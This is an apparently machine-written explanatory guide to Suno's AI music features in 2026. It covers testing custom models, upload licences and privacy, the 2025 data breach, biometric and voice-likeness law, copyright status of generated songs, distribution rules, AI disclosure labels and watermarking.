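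Choosing the best of several songs is still a sensible way to make an album. To test a feature this way, the user can generate the same number of songs with and without it, then have someone who doesn't know which are which choose the best. Picking favourites is a problem only when one version gets more attempts or the person choosing wants that version to win.

Knowing which song used the feature causes a similar error. Someone who has spent an evening recording their voice probably wants the result to be good. Suppose the feature has no effect, but this hope leads the listener, mostly without noticing, to choose its songs 65% of the time. The chance of reaching 15 out of 20 then rises from 2% to 25%, as the table above shows.

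Repeating the test until it succeeds has the same effect, but more slowly. A user who tests three useless features has about a 6% chance that at least one will reach 15, and someone who keeps rebuilding and retesting a Custom Model will eventually get a lucky score. When a result matters, such as before making a whole album with the model, the user can write 20 new prompts and run the test once more.

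## Keeping control of an uploaded voice or catalogue

People who upload a voice recording or a set of tracks to Suno still own them, but they give Suno permission to use them indefinitely, including to train its models. The current rules are in the terms of service that took effect on 3 September 2026 and the privacy policy dated 23 June 2026.

### What users agree to when they upload

The September terms give Suno a worldwide, permanent, free and irrevocable licence to copy, change and distribute uploads, make new works from them, and pass these rights on to others, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*. *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, a warning from the British composers' organization PCAM, quotes an earlier version of the terms that also lets Suno use content "to train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve the Service" and related AI models.

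Suno's terms call a Voice a "Voice Model". According to VCG's *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service* (2026), the licence includes the user's likeness and voice rights. VCG is an anonymous blogger, but a reader's comment on the newsletter zinstrel quotes a clause with the same meaning. The September terms also let Suno and other users make further use of the content or the Voice Model "without compensation to you", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *No Compensation for Content License Grant*.

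Most of this predates September. ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content* (2026) dates from 30 April, about a month after v5.5 came out. Users who didn't accept the September terms had 30 days to close their accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026), so the deadline was in early October.

Suno's broad licence covers the song in a voice sample as well as the voice, so a singer who records an unreleased chorus to create a Voice licenses the chorus too. Singing an old folk song instead would avoid this. For a Custom Model, released tracks are a safer choice than unreleased ones, although the broad licence doesn't mean that Suno plans to release anyone's demos.

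Users also make promises about other people's rights. In the spring 2026 version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI Training License Over User Submissions*, users confirmed that Suno could train on their uploads without getting further permission from anyone or paying anyone. A producer whose tracks feature a session singer may not be able to promise that.

The rule for Voices is stricter. When users create a Voice, they agree not to upload "an audio recording of another person's voice", wording that ConductAtlas found in the September terms. Read literally, this rules out a sample with backing singers, even though Suno's software accepts recordings with music and isolates the vocal. It also rules out making a Voice of a bandmate who has agreed to it. ConductAtlas' *Voice Model Creation and Restrictions* quotes the spring version, which let Suno remove any Voice it decided, "in our sole discretion",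 was not the user's own.

Suno's terms cap its liability for a user's losses at $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is more. A Pro subscriber paying $10 a month could recover at most $100, and a Premier subscriber paying $30 a month could recover at most $180. Disputes go to individual arbitration. Courts in some places may refuse to enforce these limits, and they shouldn't bind a person who never agreed to the terms, such as a singer whose voice a stranger uploaded.

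### Whether uploads train Suno's general models

Suno's privacy policy allows it to use "certain" submissions and other content to improve its services, which includes training models, according to ConductAtlas. A separate clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Biometric Data Used To Train AI Models*, allows Suno to use biometric information "to train and enhance the models that power our Services".

Whether Suno does so is less clear. Suno has said that the user data behind v6 was preference data rather than uploaded audio, but that statement doesn't commit it to doing the same for its next model. The policy also doesn't specify which submissions "certain" covers. An automated analysis by ConductAtlas found no specific procedure for objecting to training, so the safe assumption is that anything users upload could be used for training.

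Suno can delete a model it has fine-tuned for one subscriber, or the small set of added parameters if it uses LoRA. If it trains a general model on the same tracks, their influence is spread across parameters that every user shares. Deleting the audio files would not remove that influence, and retraining a large model to remove one person's tracks would be very expensive.

### How long Suno keeps the material

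| | Voice | Custom Model | My Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Suno collects | Recordings, and possibly measurements of the voice | Uploaded tracks and associated data | Activity and content |
| May it train general models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific time limit | Three years after the last interaction, for biometric information | No specific limit known | No specific limit known |
| What the user can do | Ask Suno to delete the data | Delete the model; ask Suno to delete the tracks | Edit or disable the profile; ask Suno to delete the data |

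Suno's privacy policy limits the storage of biometric information to "no longer than three (3) years following your last interaction with us", a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Biometric Data Three-Year Retention Limit* (2026). The three years start when the person stops using Suno, so the information can be stored for much longer than three years after the recording. If someone created a Voice in April 2026 and last used Suno in December 2028, Suno could keep the biometric information until December 2031.

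Suno hasn't made clear whether "biometric information" includes the original recording or only measurements taken from it. The retention limit is also separate from the licence. VCG points out that a perpetual licence doesn't mean Suno keeps voice data forever. But Suno could still have the right to use songs that contain the voice after the data is gone.

Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024) set no fixed period for storing other information and allowed Suno to keep it for as long as was "reasonably necessary". That version is still a useful guide to how Suno has handled deletion requests, but it is more than two years old and the current policy may differ.

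Suno may share biometric information with affiliates and service providers, and it processes European and British users' data in the United States, according to ConductAtlas. Suno says it doesn't sell users' information.

### How to delete a voice, tracks or an account

Suno has not said whether removing a Voice or a Custom Model from the menu also erases the audio behind it. A written request is therefore safer than relying on a delete button:

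1. Download any songs worth keeping, since account deletion is permanent.
2. Email privacy@suno.com, the address given in ConductAtlas' *Voice Recording and Content Collection*, from the address linked to the account.
3. List everything Suno should delete: the singing sample, the spoken phrase, any measurements of the voice, the Voice itself, the uploaded tracks and the Custom Models.
4. Ask Suno to stop using the material for training, to say whether it has already done so, and to explain anything it intends to keep.
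5. Wait for an answer before closing the account, because Suno may need to confirm who is asking. The 2024 notice required people using their rights under American state privacy laws to supply at least two pieces of personal information.
6. To close the account in the phone app, tap the profile photo, then the gear, scroll down and tap Delete account.

The last step is deleting the account. Suno's *How do I delete my account?* warns that songs and personal details can't be recovered afterwards, but this doesn't prove that Suno has erased every copy.

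In its 2024 notice, Suno promised to act on a request within a "reasonable period" but said it could keep information it needed for a contract, an audit or a legal proceeding, as well as data it had made anonymous. With several copyright cases pending, Suno may have to preserve some records it would otherwise delete.

### How a private Voice can end up in someone else's song

Only the account holder can generate new songs directly from a Voice. But Suno says other users can cover or remix a song made with it, "allowing your voice to appear in their creations", if the owner has allowed remixes and has either published the song or shared a direct link.

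Suppose a singer sends her band a link to a demo and leaves remixing on. The drummer posts the link in a group chat, and a stranger uses the demo to make a cover with different lyrics. The new song may still sound like her, even though the stranger never had access to her Voice or had to pass Suno's voice check. Suno hasn't explained how this works, but presumably the cover uses the finished song, including her voice, as its audio input.

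**Users can prevent this by turning off remixing in a song's Publish options before sharing it.** New songs are "Private/Link Only" by default, according to Suno's *Making Music*, but that doesn't stop someone who has the link from remixing them. The remix setting needs to be checked for each song made with a Voice, including those from the v5.5 period.

Suno has not said what happens to existing covers if the owner turns remixing off later. The licence is irrevocable, so the owner can't assume they will disappear. The setting also can't stop someone from recording the song as it plays and copying the voice with other software.

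### The November 2025 data breach

A hacker broke into Suno's systems in November 2025. The public learned of it in July 2026 from 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The hacker claimed to have got in by stealing one employee's login details, according to Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users*.

404 Media first reported that the hacker could see information on hundreds of thousands of customers. The breach notification service Have I Been Pwned later found 55.3 million unique email addresses in the stolen data, according to SecurityWeek. The higher figure is more reliable because it comes from a count of that data.

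For most people, the leak exposed an email address, or a phone number if they had used one to sign up. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* reports that it also included tens of thousands of purchase records from Stripe, a payment company. These contained names, home addresses, amounts paid, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of payment cards. Suno said it had no access to full card numbers in Stripe.

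Music Business Worldwide reported in August that Suno had confirmed the breach, which fits the company's comment about card numbers. CPO Magazine wrote that Suno had not acknowledged it, but that was probably out of date or mistaken.

The breach happened four months before Suno launched Voices and Custom Models, so it can't have exposed any Voices or the recordings people later made for them. It matters to someone deciding whether to upload a voice now mainly because about eight months passed before users could read about it. People who had accounts in 2025 have reason to be wary of emails that mention a real Suno purchase, since a scammer could have taken the details from the leaked records.

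### How biometric laws treat a voiceprint

A voiceprint, unlike an ordinary recording, is a set of measurements that can identify the speaker. Suno's voice check probably uses speaker embeddings, in which case it creates something close to a voiceprint. VCG reports that Suno acknowledges in its privacy policy that the analysis behind Voices may count as biometric, depending on which law applies.

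Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest such laws in the United States, and it explicitly protects voiceprints. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing why it is being collected and how long it will be kept, and must get a written release, which can be electronic. The company can't sell the voiceprint and must publish a schedule for destroying the voiceprints it holds.

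Under that schedule, the company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first. Suno's policy matches the three-year limit. An Illinois user who deletes a Voice could reasonably argue that the voiceprint has served its purpose and that Suno shouldn't wait three years to destroy it.

People can sue under the Illinois law without proving financial loss. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Suno's terms would cap damages at $100 for most Pro subscribers, and a court or arbitrator would have to decide whether that cap applies. The law protects the person the voiceprint describes, so someone who never signed a release may also have a claim if a stranger uploaded their voice.

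The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives more weight to why a company uses the data. A recording linked to a person is always personal data. Biometric data gets stronger protection when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely, and explicit consent is the usual way to make that lawful. Suno's voice check has a similar purpose, so the stronger rule probably applies to it. It is less clear whether the rule also covers generating a song from the same recording, since the purpose is different.

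People covered by the GDPR can ask for a copy of their data, withdraw consent and request deletion. ConductAtlas notes that European and British users can also object to processing based on a company's "legitimate interests", which may be Suno's basis for training. A company normally has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Complaining to a national data protection authority is free.

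Suno hasn't explained why Voices is unavailable in some places.

### What to do about unauthorized use

The right response depends on what the other person copied.

| What happened | What to try first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploaded the artist's recording | Copyright notice | The artist may not own the recording |
| A generated song copies a melody or lyrics | Copyright notice for the composition | A similar style is not enough |
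| A new song imitates someone's voice | Report to Suno, then a voice-likeness claim | The law varies by place |
| Someone covered a song shared with remixing on | Turn off remixing and report the cover | The owner allowed remixes |
| Someone trained a private Custom Model on the artist's tracks | Ask Suno to investigate | Usually no way to find out |

The uploader may delete the song, so it helps to save its link, the username, the date and a copy of the audio before contacting anyone. Users can report a Voice in the app, but the victim will usually have only a song to report, and the report should explain whose voice it imitates. Including a genuine recording for comparison should help. If the song is also on a streaming service, it needs to be reported there separately.

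**Copyright notices.** American law gives online services a strong incentive to remove infringing material after a valid notice. The notice must identify the original work and the copy, give contact details, be signed, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The sender must also declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner. The uploader can dispute the notice, and the service can then restore the song after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

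Takedown notices work poorly against voice cloning. In the United States, copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, so a new performance that merely imitates them doesn't infringe it. A song that uses a cloned voice and a new melody may therefore copy nothing that copyright protects.

In the United States, state law provides most of the protection for a person's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also applies to software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. Suno could argue that its generator has many other uses, so the person who made and published the song may be easier to hold liable. In California, courts have protected famous singers against advertisers who hired soundalikes, but those rulings help little-known singers less. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill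 reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice.

A New York case shows that protection for a cloned voice can depend on which law the claim is brought under. Two voice actors sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, for cloning theirs. In July 2025 the court dismissed their copyright claim over the use of their voices in training, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). It also dismissed a federal claim of false association because Lovo hadn't used the clones to endorse a product. But the court let the actors proceed with claims for breach of contract and under New York's civil rights law, which protects a person's voice against commercial use without consent.

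The actors said they had agreed only to limited uses of their recordings. A Suno user who accepted the September terms would find it harder to make that argument against Suno, but not against a stranger who never had their permission. Jason Isbell's class action may show whether musicians can bring likeness claims against Suno.

**Denmark.** In 2025 the Danish government proposed changing copyright law to require a person's consent before anyone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their voice or appearance. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and satire and parody would be among the exceptions. This would suit ordinary people better than California's rule because they wouldn't have to be famous, but it wouldn't help against a song that someone kept in a private library. The planned start date was 31 March 2026. Whether the law is in force and its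 final wording are worth checking before relying on it.

Misuse of an artist's music is hardest to act on when it involves a private Custom Model, because outsiders can't see which tracks a subscriber uploaded. A suspiciously similar song isn't proof, since ordinary v6 might produce something close from a good style description. An artist can send Suno a link to the song and a list of their own tracks and ask it to check the account's uploads, but Suno hasn't promised to do this. If Suno refuses, a lawsuit may be the only way to get the upload records, and the artist would need enough evidence to start one.

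## Publishing and selling the songs

Paying subscribers can sell the songs they make on Suno, but they often can't stop other people from copying them. A release usually goes in this order:

1. Check that the account was on a paid plan when Suno generated the song.
2. Download the song from Suno before the subscription ends.
3. Listen for any resemblance to an existing song, and hold the song back if there is one. Suno's terms and pricing page don't promise to cover a subscriber's costs if someone makes a copyright claim, according to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a guide by a California attorney.
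4. Read the distributor's current rules on AI music.
5. State how AI contributed to the song when uploading it.
6. Register the parts that a person wrote or performed.
7. Save a record of who and what went into the song.

### The plan and the download

When v5.5 came out, subscribers could put songs they had made during a paid subscription on streaming services, sell them as albums or license them for film, TV and games, according to Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?*. Since 3 September 2026, they also have to download each song from Suno as a paying subscriber. Music Business Worldwide points out that subscribers can't release, sell or license a song in their library until they have used a download on it.

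| | When v5.5 launched | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for selling a song | Made on a paid plan | Made on a paid plan and downloaded from Suno on one |
| Song made on the free plan | Personal use only | Personal use only |
| Remix of another user's song | Personal use only | Personal use only, even after a paid download |
| After cancelling | Songs made while subscribed probably kept their rights | Only songs already downloaded can be sold |
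| Hidden markers in the file | None announced | Suno can mark the plan and download status |

The download rule also covers v5.5 songs, so someone who made an album in April and never saved it now needs a paid plan to release it. A subscriber who downloads a song under these rules keeps the right to sell it permanently, even after cancelling. Studio exports from a Premier account presumably count as downloads too, since Suno provides the export feature.

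Subscribing later doesn't give a user commercial rights to a song made on the free plan, according to Suno's *Can I distribute my songs to Spotify, etc?*. The August notice is less clear, because it promises commercial rights for "any song" that a user downloads as a paying subscriber. Terms.Law advises against assuming that this includes old free songs. It is safer to make a new version while subscribed. Users can reuse lyrics they wrote themselves, which they own on any plan, according to Suno's *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?*.

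The ban on selling Remixes seems to apply to songs that involve two users. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas makes each Remix a joint work of "you and the Remixer", if any copyright exists in it. A user's cover of their own song is therefore probably not a Remix in this sense. VCG also cautions against applying the ban to every cover or edit.

Songs made with a Voice follow the ordinary rules for publishing and selling. The permission covers only the songs, so a singer can sell an album but can't rent out the Voice itself.

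### Permission, ownership and copyright

A user who asks "Do I own this song?" may be asking any of three questions, and each has a different answer.

Suno's contract decides whether Suno lets the user sell the song. For a song that meets the conditions above, it does.

Ownership is harder to establish. The September terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, give Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output that Suno owns. Like a quitclaim deed for a house, this transfers whatever rights Suno has without promising that it has any. If nobody owns the melody of a generated song, the terms don't make the subscriber its owner.

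Whether the user can stop other people from copying the song depends on copyright law. Suno can't create a copyright by contract, and it doesn't promise in its terms that one will exist. It also warns there that another user may get the same or similar output.

Suno's statements about ownership have added to the confusion. Its help pages used to say that subscribers owned their songs. After the Warner settlement, Suno changed the wording to say that subscribers "generally are not considered the owner", according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. In August 2026, VCG found that Suno was still telling subscribers on its homepage that they "own what you generate". The terms are the best guide because they are the contract. Together with the help page, they seem to mean that Suno gives up its claim to the songs, but that the user may still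 not own much in law.

The assignment doesn't mention Platinum. This is probably an oversight, because Suno's August notice listed Pro and Premier as the only paid plans. A Platinum subscriber with a valuable song could ask Suno to confirm in writing whether the assignment covers their plan.

### What the US Copyright Office protects

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't generally make someone the author of the result. People can claim their own material if it remains perceptible in the result, as well as their creative selection, arrangement or modification. VCG and Jack Righteous' *The Truth About Owning AI Music (Most Creators Are Wrong)* both summarize the position this way.

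The reasoning depends on how much control the user has over the song. A prompt describes what the user wants, but the software determines the notes. The Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again. A month earlier, Universal Music Group (2024) had similarly argued to the Office that the user supplies a genre and some general characteristics, and the algorithm determines the rest. Universal competes with AI songs, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the Office reached much the same conclusion.

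Copyright can cover the parts of a person's own work that remain perceptible in AI output. For example, an artist fed a hand-drawn picture into an image generator, and the outlines of the drawing remained visible in the result. The Copyright Office registered the visible parts of the drawing and excluded what the software had added. The closest musical equivalent is a tune that the user composed, uploaded and can still hear in the finished song.

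Terms.Law suggests that generating dozens of versions and making significant editorial choices may help establish authorship. Picking the best of 40 songs is probably a weak claim to authorship, because the user didn't decide any of the notes. Taking a verse from one song and a chorus from another, then reordering them, is a stronger claim. Even then, copyright would protect only the arrangement, not the generated parts.

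In the main later ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Stephen Thaler had named his software as the sole author of an image, so the appeals court didn't have to decide how much human input is enough. A Colorado lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, raises that question more directly because the artist used at least 624 prompts. For anyone whose claim to authorship rests on prompts, it is worth checking whether the Colorado court has ruled.

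Copyright rules may differ in other countries. British law grants copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for their creation. This could favour Suno users, but Terms.Law notes that nobody has tested the rule on modern AI music, and the British government has considered abolishing it.

### Three songs

Suppose a Pro subscriber makes three songs on v6 and downloads them. The first comes from the prompt "upbeat pop song about summer". The second uses the subscriber's own lyrics and a Voice. For the third, the subscriber trains a Custom Model on a set that includes one of their earlier recordings, then uses it to generate a new song. Suno's contract lets the subscriber sell all three, but their copyright status differs.

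| Part of the song | Prompt alone | Own lyrics and a Voice | Custom Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Probably unprotected | Protected | Protected if the user wrote them |
| Melody and harmony | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Protected only where they repeat the user's earlier composition |
| Sound of the singer | No copyright | No copyright, but likeness laws may apply | No copyright, but likeness laws may apply |
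| The new recording | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |

If a stranger uploads a copy of the first song, the subscriber may have no copyright claim against them. This may not matter for background music in a video, since the subscriber can still earn money from the song, but it matters more if a client wants exclusive rights.

The subscriber has a strong claim to the lyrics of the second song and can object if someone else sings them without permission. Using a Voice adds little to that claim, because the vocal in the finished song is new and only resembles the subscriber's recording. Someone who also composed the melody would do better to upload a sung demo and have Suno cover it, because the tune could then remain perceptible in the result.

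The third song is the most uncertain. The subscriber keeps every right in the earlier recording, but a Custom Model mainly learns style, which copyright doesn't protect. If the new song repeats the old chorus, the old composition's copyright protects that chorus, and training the model adds no further protection. The repeated chorus may also trigger an automatic copyright match with the subscriber's own earlier release, perhaps with the claim in a former label's name.

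Copyright protects whatever the subscriber later adds to any of the three songs. Someone who downloads the stems, replaces the synthetic vocal with their own singing and records a guitar part has a claim to both performances, but the copyright status of the unaltered drums stays the same.

### What to register

The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance requires copyright applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. For the second song, the subscriber would claim "lyrics". If they later add a guitar part, they could also claim that performance. The first song probably has nothing to register.

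Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, have similar rules. ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada announced in October 2025 that they accept compositions partly generated by AI, but not those generated entirely by AI. The second song should qualify because of its lyrics.

YouTube's Content ID finds copies of a recording in other people's videos, and enrolling a recording requires exclusive rights to it. A distributor may offer to enrol a release automatically. A user who declines this for a prompt-only song avoids making claims they can't support against other people.

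### Choosing a distributor

Most independent artists reach Spotify and Apple Music through a distributor, and the rules for doing so changed twice in 2026. On 30 April, Believe and TuneCore began automatically blocking songs from unlicensed AI models, including v5.5. The companies described their detection software as 99% reliable at identifying the model behind a song (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026*).

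Believe and TuneCore became Suno's partners in September. Shulman (2026) wrote in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* that songs made with the new industry partner model would become eligible for distribution through the two companies. A v6 song should therefore qualify, but the announcement doesn't extend to v5.5 songs. Users might get around this by covering an old song on v6, but that would produce a new recording, and neither side has addressed the idea.

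DistroKid carries more AI music than any other distributor in the available counts. Houghton (2026) reports in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that a study by the recording industry body IFPI found that 75.8% of the AI-generated tracks it reviewed came through DistroKid and that Suno had made 90.4% of them. DistroKid's share of AI releases is about twice its share of all new music, which is estimated at 30% to 40%.

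DistroKid requires uploaders to own all the rights in their music, and it is unclear how this applies to a melody that nobody owns. The uploader can truthfully say that Suno has given up its claim and that no one else contributed, but that isn't quite the same as owning all the rights. It would be sensible to ask DistroKid's support team before a release and save the answer.

Universal sued DistroKid in September 2026 over what it called AI "slop" and unauthorized remixes. In the following weeks, musicians reported that their songs had disappeared from streaming services, including acoustic recordings with no samples and covers they had paid to license. One musician, McGwire, lost six songs. The stated reason for one removal was an uncleared sample, but the song he had supposedly sampled came out two years after his own. DistroKid told Houghton that it had removed "a very small number" of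 recordings in response to Universal's claims. It is unclear from these reports how many removals were mistakes, but dated project files can help musicians dispute one by showing when they made a song.

Universal and Sony have since asked a court to make DistroKid disclose how many songs its AI-detection software flags each month and how much those songs earn, according to Houghton (2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). They want the figures for their case against Suno. DistroKid may tighten its rules again while these cases continue, so a policy page read in summer is no longer reliable.

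### Disclosing AI use

Distributors increasingly ask about AI in separate fields for different parts of a song. The distributor LabelGrid has three such fields, which separate the composition from the audio. Each uses the same scale: no AI, minor assistance, material portions generated by AI, or entirely AI-generated. LabelGrid passes the answers to the streaming services.

The prompt-only song is accurately labeled "entirely AI-generated" for both composition and audio. For the song with the user's own lyrics, the accurate label for the composition is "material portions", because Suno wrote the tune. Its audio is still entirely AI-generated, even though the singer sounds like the user, so listing a Voice as a human performance would be wrong.

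Streaming services do different things with this information:

| Service | Rule in late 2026 | A real singer who releases Voice songs under their own name |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | AI Credits describe how the artist used AI; an AI Persona badge marks artificial identities | Can add credits; shouldn't get the badge |
| Apple Music | Labels for music in which AI played a material role | Should expect a label |
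| Deezer | Restricts discovery of AI music; pays nothing for fake streams it detects | May reach fewer new listeners |
| YouTube | Allows monetization but increasingly requires disclosure | Should disclose and be ready for automatic copyright matches |

Spotify's badge has the largest known consequence. Spotify announced in August that it would leave AI Personas out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, though people can still search for their music and follow them. According to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*, artists can apply the badge themselves, and Spotify adds "Likely AI Persona" to profiles that it judges to have photorealistic AI-generated identities. Human reviewers work alongside detection software and start with the profiles with the largest audiences.

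Spotify says its badge is about "the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A songwriter with a real name and photograph could therefore release a fully generated album without a badge, and an invented singer with an AI portrait could get one even if a person wrote the lyrics. Apple's labels instead concern AI's part in making the music, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*.

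In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) objects that Spotify has turned an informational label into a way of deciding who gets an audience. This fairly describes the effect, which gives artists a reason not to label themselves. Spotify replies that listeners dislike discovering that a seemingly human artist is artificial. Suno users can best avoid this problem by keeping a truthful profile.

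Deezer's payment rule targets fraud. The company reported in July that fully AI-generated music had at times exceeded half of its daily uploads but made up only 1% to 3% of listening, according to VCG. It also reported that as many as 85% of streams of this music in 2025 were fraudulent. The rule poses little risk to users with real listeners, but it is safer to avoid promoters who guarantee a number of plays.

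### Watermarks and the European marking duty

Streaming services don't have to rely on artists to disclose that they used Suno. On 6 August, Shulman (2026) announced in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno had started introducing tools to identify its songs on other platforms and would add watermarking and fingerprinting within weeks. By 8 September, he described both as "recently introduced".

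In a study of AI audio, the European Commission (2026) treats metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting as separate methods. Metadata is a text label in the file, and converting the file can remove it. A watermark is a faint signal in the sound itself. Fingerprinting, which is also used to screen uploads to Suno, adds no label or signal to the song.

Suno hasn't published its watermarking method, but a simple one shows how a signal can be too quiet to notice and still be detectable. Let x be the music and w a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The marked song is

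y = x + a × w

where a is very small. The detector multiplies y by w, sample by sample, and takes the average. The result is close to 0 for unmarked music and close to a for marked music. Ten seconds of one channel contain 480,000 samples, which reduces chance variation in the average by a factor of about 693, the square root of 480,000. A pattern at 1% of the music's typical level would then stand out at about seven times the chance variation. Real systems need more than this to survive compression, trimming and changes of speed.

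Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno's terms allow it to mark a song with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted. Suno can't know whether a download was permitted until someone downloads the song, so it presumably adds that marker then. If so, v5.5 songs downloaded today may carry the marker, while copies saved in spring probably don't. A distributor that can read the marker could reject a song from a free trial.

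Users agree not to remove or obscure these markers in order to hide where a song came from. Ordinary mixing, mastering and file conversion are allowed, even if they happen to weaken a marker.

The European Union's AI Act requires generative AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but services already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Suno's watermark may be meant to meet the requirement, although Shulman doesn't mention the deadline in either of his posts. Because v6 came out in September, Suno may not have qualified for the extra time, but the requirement now applies either way.

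The marking duty falls on Suno, not on the person selling the song. Under a separate rule, anyone who publishes AI audio in the course of business must disclose that it is artificial if it could pass for a real recording of an existing person. For creative works, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A commercial song in the user's own Voice may fall under this rule, so a line in the credits such as "vocals generated with AI from my own voice" is a simple precaution.

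### A record for each song

Jack Righteous warns that a distributor's approval doesn't settle who has rights in a song, and that a platform may ask questions later. It is easiest to write the record on the day of the download and keep it with the original recordings, lyric drafts, prompts, receipts and a copy of Suno's terms from that date. The example is for an invented song with the user's own lyrics, a Voice and a guitar part added later.

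| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Song | "Harbour Lights", with its Suno link |
| Plan and model | Pro, v6 |
| Dates | Generated 4 December 2026; downloaded 5 December, with stems |
| Source recordings | Voice sample recorded at home on 12 October; no Custom Model |
| Authorship | Lyrics by the user, first draft 1 December; melody and original arrangement by Suno |
| Consent | User's own voice; written permission from the guitarist to release her part |
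| Edits | Replaced the generated guitar with a live one; cut the second bridge |
| AI disclosure | Composition and audio: material portions generated by AI |
| Registration | Lyrics by the user; guitar performance only if the guitarist transfers her rights or joins the claim |
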